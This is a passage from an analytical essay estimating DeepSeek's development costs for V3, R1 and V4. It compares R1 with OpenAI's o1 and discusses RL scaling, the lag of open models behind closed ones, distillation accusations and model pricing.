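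Inefficient RL could push the shares in the other direction. Denain and Wu allow for RL using chips less efficiently than pre-training, but R1-Zero's chips seem to have done only 1% to 3% of the arithmetic they were capable of. If other developers' RL was as inefficient, their final runs cost more than these estimates suggest. Only a large error would change the main finding, though, since even MiniMax's final runs would have to cost more than twice the estimate to account for half of its R&D compute.

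Applying the three companies' shares to DeepSeek gives the development row in the first table:

$5.87 million ÷ 22.6% ≈ $26 million

$5.87 million ÷ 9.6% ≈ $61 million

This range is only a rough guide, because the shares are for companies over a year, not individual models, and come from only three companies. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders, which would put DeepSeek towards the lower end. But DeepSeek designed much of V3's architecture itself, which takes experiments. The range also excludes staff costs. Still, based on this range, the chip time behind V3 and R1 appears to have cost tens of millions of dollars, well above DeepSeek's published total and well below SemiAnalysis's estimate for the whole company.

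OpenAI's spending has grown sharply since the year Epoch AI analysed. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute at about $9 billion for 2025. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes, including serving users, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the money DeepSeek raised in 2026

DeepSeek's own final runs have grown too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens. The formula that Epoch AI used for V3 gives a rough idea of the cost:

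| Model | Pre-training operations | Cost at V3's price per operation |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.3 million |
| V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | About $16 million |
| V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | About $4 million |

The V4 figures are based on the same chips, efficiency and rental prices as in 2024, any of which may have changed. They also leave out post-training, which had become more elaborate. DeepSeek used fine-tuning and RL to train a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, and then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' abilities.

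Even if the true cost of V4 was several times higher, it would be small next to the money DeepSeek raised in 2026. High-Flyer had funded the company until June of that year, when DeepSeek closed its first outside round at more than $7 billion (Dina, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, 2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised (China Money Network, *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL*, 2026).

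By late October, DeepSeek had raised another 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15.8 billion. It had doubled its target during the round, partly because Nvidia's high-end chips kept getting more expensive and partly to protect itself in case an AI bubble burst, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site The Information. The round valued the company at about $75 billion before the new money, according to Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026).

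The second round alone is nearly 800 times the $20 million estimated for pre-training both V4 models, which shows that DeepSeek and its investors expect to need far more than the cost of a final run. The ratio doesn't measure V4's development cost, because the money has to cover future spending on chips, staff and service to users.

China Money Network reports that DeepSeek has also hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare for a possible listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute when they listed. A similar disclosure from DeepSeek would allow a much better estimate of its development costs than other companies' figures do.

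## Whether a cheap model means a cheap frontier

DeepSeek trained R1 cheaply once it had V3-Base. The popular argument concludes from this that frontier capability in general is cheap. Whether that follows depends partly on how close R1 came to the frontier and how long other models had already been there.

### R1 against o1

*DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China, so it took o1's scores on the standard tests from official reports.

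| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 75% | 80% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 performed about equally on contest problems. o1 led by less than one problem out of 15 on the 2025 mathematics contest, which is the cleaner test because it took place after DeepSeek had trained R1.

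The gap on SimpleQA is much larger. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pre-training, and RL on mathematics and code adds little. V3 scored 24.9% on the same test and OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 38.2%, so DeepSeek probably started from a base model with less factual knowledge than OpenAI's. R1 matched o1 best on the skills improved by RL, the cheap stage of training.

OpenAI had also released a reasoning model before DeepSeek did, with a preview of o1 in September 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had an equal or better score to the day the open model's weights became public. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind.

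### Why the second arrival costs less

OpenAI hasn't published what o1 cost, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek paid less for its reasoning stage than OpenAI did. In general, though, reaching a level of capability costs less the second time.

Better algorithms can reduce the computation needed for training. R1-Zero's chips spent much of their time idle. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested a newer arrangement in which some chips generate answers continuously while others train the model and send over updated weights. It reached about the same final performance with less computation.

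Developers also learn from each other's published results. The Chinese developer MiniMax found that small numerical mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them were disrupting RL. Its fix was to use more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. When Khatri and colleagues adopted this fix, the estimated ceiling on their model's success rate rose from 52% to 61%. DeepSeek's account of its failed experiments with small models and step-by-step rewards likewise saves later developers money.

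Newer chips do more work per dollar, too, and a follower can train on the outputs of a stronger model. DeepSeek tested the benefit of such training on Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of RL, and 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples prepared for R1. The second score is seven points below R1's. The fine-tuning would have cost less than $5,000 at V3's pre-training cost per token, adjusted for the size of the model.

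The $5,000 is a real saving for anyone who has the examples, but DeepSeek had to train R1-Zero and part of R1 before the examples existed. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly calls distillation economical and effective, but adds that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei replied to the excitement over R1 within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He headed a competitor and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But he made specific claims that can be checked against later evidence.

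He starts from the premise that results improve steadily as developers spend more on training. New ideas and better chips lower the cost of any given result, and he guessed that this cost was falling about fourfold a year. In his view, companies use the savings to train stronger models and end up spending more, because stronger models are worth so much more.

Spending on RL for reasoning was new, and Amodei wrote that it was "small for all players" and that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies were already working to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could build good reasoning models if they had a strong base model, and he thought R1 had probably been very cheap to make from V3.

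The $294,000 that DeepSeek published eight months later falls within his range. The gain was also as large as he described. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, puts V3's lag behind proprietary models at 9.8 months in December 2024. A month later, R1's lag was 130 days, just over four months, by Raschka's calculation. The comparison is rough because the two calculations use different indexes, but it suggests that DeepSeek made up more than half of its lag in the cheapest part of the work.

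Amodei is less convincing on V3, whose cost he called "on trend". Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. If costs fall fourfold a year, an equally good model should have cost a quarter to a third as much by the time of V3. He judged V3 to be weaker, which he took to roughly halve the expected cost again, to about an eighth of that of the American models.

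If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was a bit less than a fifth of that, and DeepSeek did slightly worse than the trend. But that conclusion depends on two of Amodei's estimates. In 2020, his team estimated that algorithms improved by a factor of 1.68 a year, not counting hardware or engineering. At that rate, the expected saving is only about 3.4-fold, and DeepSeek's was well above that.

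R1's implications for frontier costs depend more on whether the reasoning stage stayed cheap. Amodei agreed with the enthusiasts that R1 had cost little, but he expected the low cost to be temporary.

### How RL budgets grew

Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. They put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of its pre-training compute, measured in GPU-hours. The share of actual arithmetic was far lower because the chips were idle so much during RL. On a base model like V3, a tenfold increase would bring RL to 37.5% of the pre-training hours, and a second tenfold increase would bring it to almost four times those hours.

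Nine months after R1's release, these researchers from Meta and several universities had used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their own study comparing RL methods. That was nearly three times what DeepSeek used for the whole reasoning stage, and their chips were newer and faster. Most of the experiments were on a model with only 8 billion parameters, and one run on that model took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero.

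They also measured how the returns diminish. For a fixed model and set of training problems, they found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = largest possible gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used, M is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a developer who uses a third of M gets 25% of the possible gain. Tripling the compute raises that to 50%, tripling it again raises it to 75%, and a third tripling raises it to only 90%. The third tripling adds nine times as much compute as the first but raises the gain by 15 percentage points instead of 25.

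R1-Zero was still improving quickly during training. A developer whose model is near its performance ceiling needs a better method or a larger model to raise that ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that larger models had higher ceilings, but larger models also cost more to pre-train and to train with RL.

Training on harder tasks also costs more. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1 because checking each attempt took too long, and R1 hardly improved on V3 in that field. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the best closed models could handle software tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours. Training on tasks that long probably takes far more computation per attempt than training on contest problems with one-line answers.

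### Whether a lead is worth paying for

A critic of the leading companies can accept all of this and still think they overspend. If followers reach each new level within months and for much less money, the leader's enormous budget buys only a few months of higher prices before they catch up. This argument is better than the popular one because it doesn't depend on R1 having matched the frontier in everything or on $294,000 being its full cost.

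The delay is short. Raschka calculates that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and Mozilla uses data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

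| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks may be the better guide, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Even so, Amodei's prediction that few companies would keep up has not come true so far. He expected the period in which several could build good reasoning models to end rapidly, but almost two years later followers were still only months behind.

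In Mozilla's data, open models are improving faster than closed ones. The length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That may be too much to expect, because part of the open models' speed comes from following the closed ones.

The evidence that followers spend much less is weaker. A lag of months doesn't show how much they spent to keep it that short. DeepSeek, the usual example of a cheap follower, raised more than $22 billion in 2026, so R1's $294,000 is a poor guide to what catching up cost by then.

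The value of a short lead depends on what customers need. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reports that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on one index, at 60% of the price. It considers either kind of model good enough for tasks shorter than eight hours. The AI newsletter Interconnects says that costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a given task, but that many people still pay for the most intelligent model and closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term outlook as a question of economics more than of ability.

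Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A quarter is about as long as the lead Raschka measured, so a lead of that length would be worth about $17 billion if customers paid Anthropic only for being ahead. The true value is lower because they also pay for reliability, support and products built around the model.

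Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, so the company was close to breaking even. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, which may be a sign of pressure from cheaper competitors, but the reduction was less than 4% of revenue.

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Much of that capacity will serve customers, so the total isn't the price of a frontier model. But the commitment is strong evidence for Amodei's claim that companies respond to cheaper training by spending more. The commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic needs to keep growing fast. If followers force prices down, the critic could be right that the spending was a bad investment.

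A low training cost for DeepSeek-R1 wouldn't make the frontier cheap. Companies that follow the leaders save money because others have already found out what works and released models they can learn from. If the leaders stopped, the next company to advance would have to pay for the experiments itself.

### Distillation as an unpriced input

An AI lab may benefit from a leading lab's work in ways that a table of GPU-hours doesn't show. R1's known link to OpenAI's models is indirect. *DeepSeek-R1* states that DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have picked up knowledge from those models, although DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such text.

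These answers are very unlikely to have come from o1. V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the o1 preview, and o1 hid its full reasoning from users. DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1. The RL-trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version, so RL can improve reasoning without examples from o1. The experiment doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs elsewhere in R1's training, but the company denied this to *Nature*'s referees.

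If OpenAI's text did help V3-Base, $294,000 would still be the correct cost of the chip time but a less complete account of what R1 required. Any other company that collects text from the web would get the same help for free.

The 2026 accusations concern a broader and more deliberate practice. In September, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. They named six companies, including DeepSeek, The Next Web reported that month. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

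Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and used them to build 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times. But according to Reuters, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for computing power.

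All of this bears on how cheaply followers can keep up, but none of it is evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If so, American companies could slow their rivals by restricting access to their models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Restrictions would achieve less if they are right.

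American and Chinese AI companies build on each other's work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have based products on Chinese open models.

### Low prices for users

A model that is cheap to use also isn't necessarily cheap to train. The cost of using a model depends heavily on how many parameters it uses for each token, while the cost of pre-training depends on both that number and the amount of training text. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses far fewer parameters per token than V3, so it needs only about 35% as much arithmetic to generate each token. But DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as much text, so its pre-training took about 76% as much arithmetic as V3's.

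A developer can spread the training cost over all the tokens the model generates. Pre-training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating text, so pre-training V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens took about as much arithmetic as generating 96 trillion. If the model generates many times that number for users, training adds little to the cost of each answer. A company that downloads an open model and sells access to it doesn't have to recover any training cost.

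Prices also depend on competition and on how much profit the seller wants. At launch, R1 was more than 90% cheaper to use than o1, yet Amodei thought the two models were of similar scale. He also noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost every test at about a tenth of the price. Spending on new models kept rising during those months.
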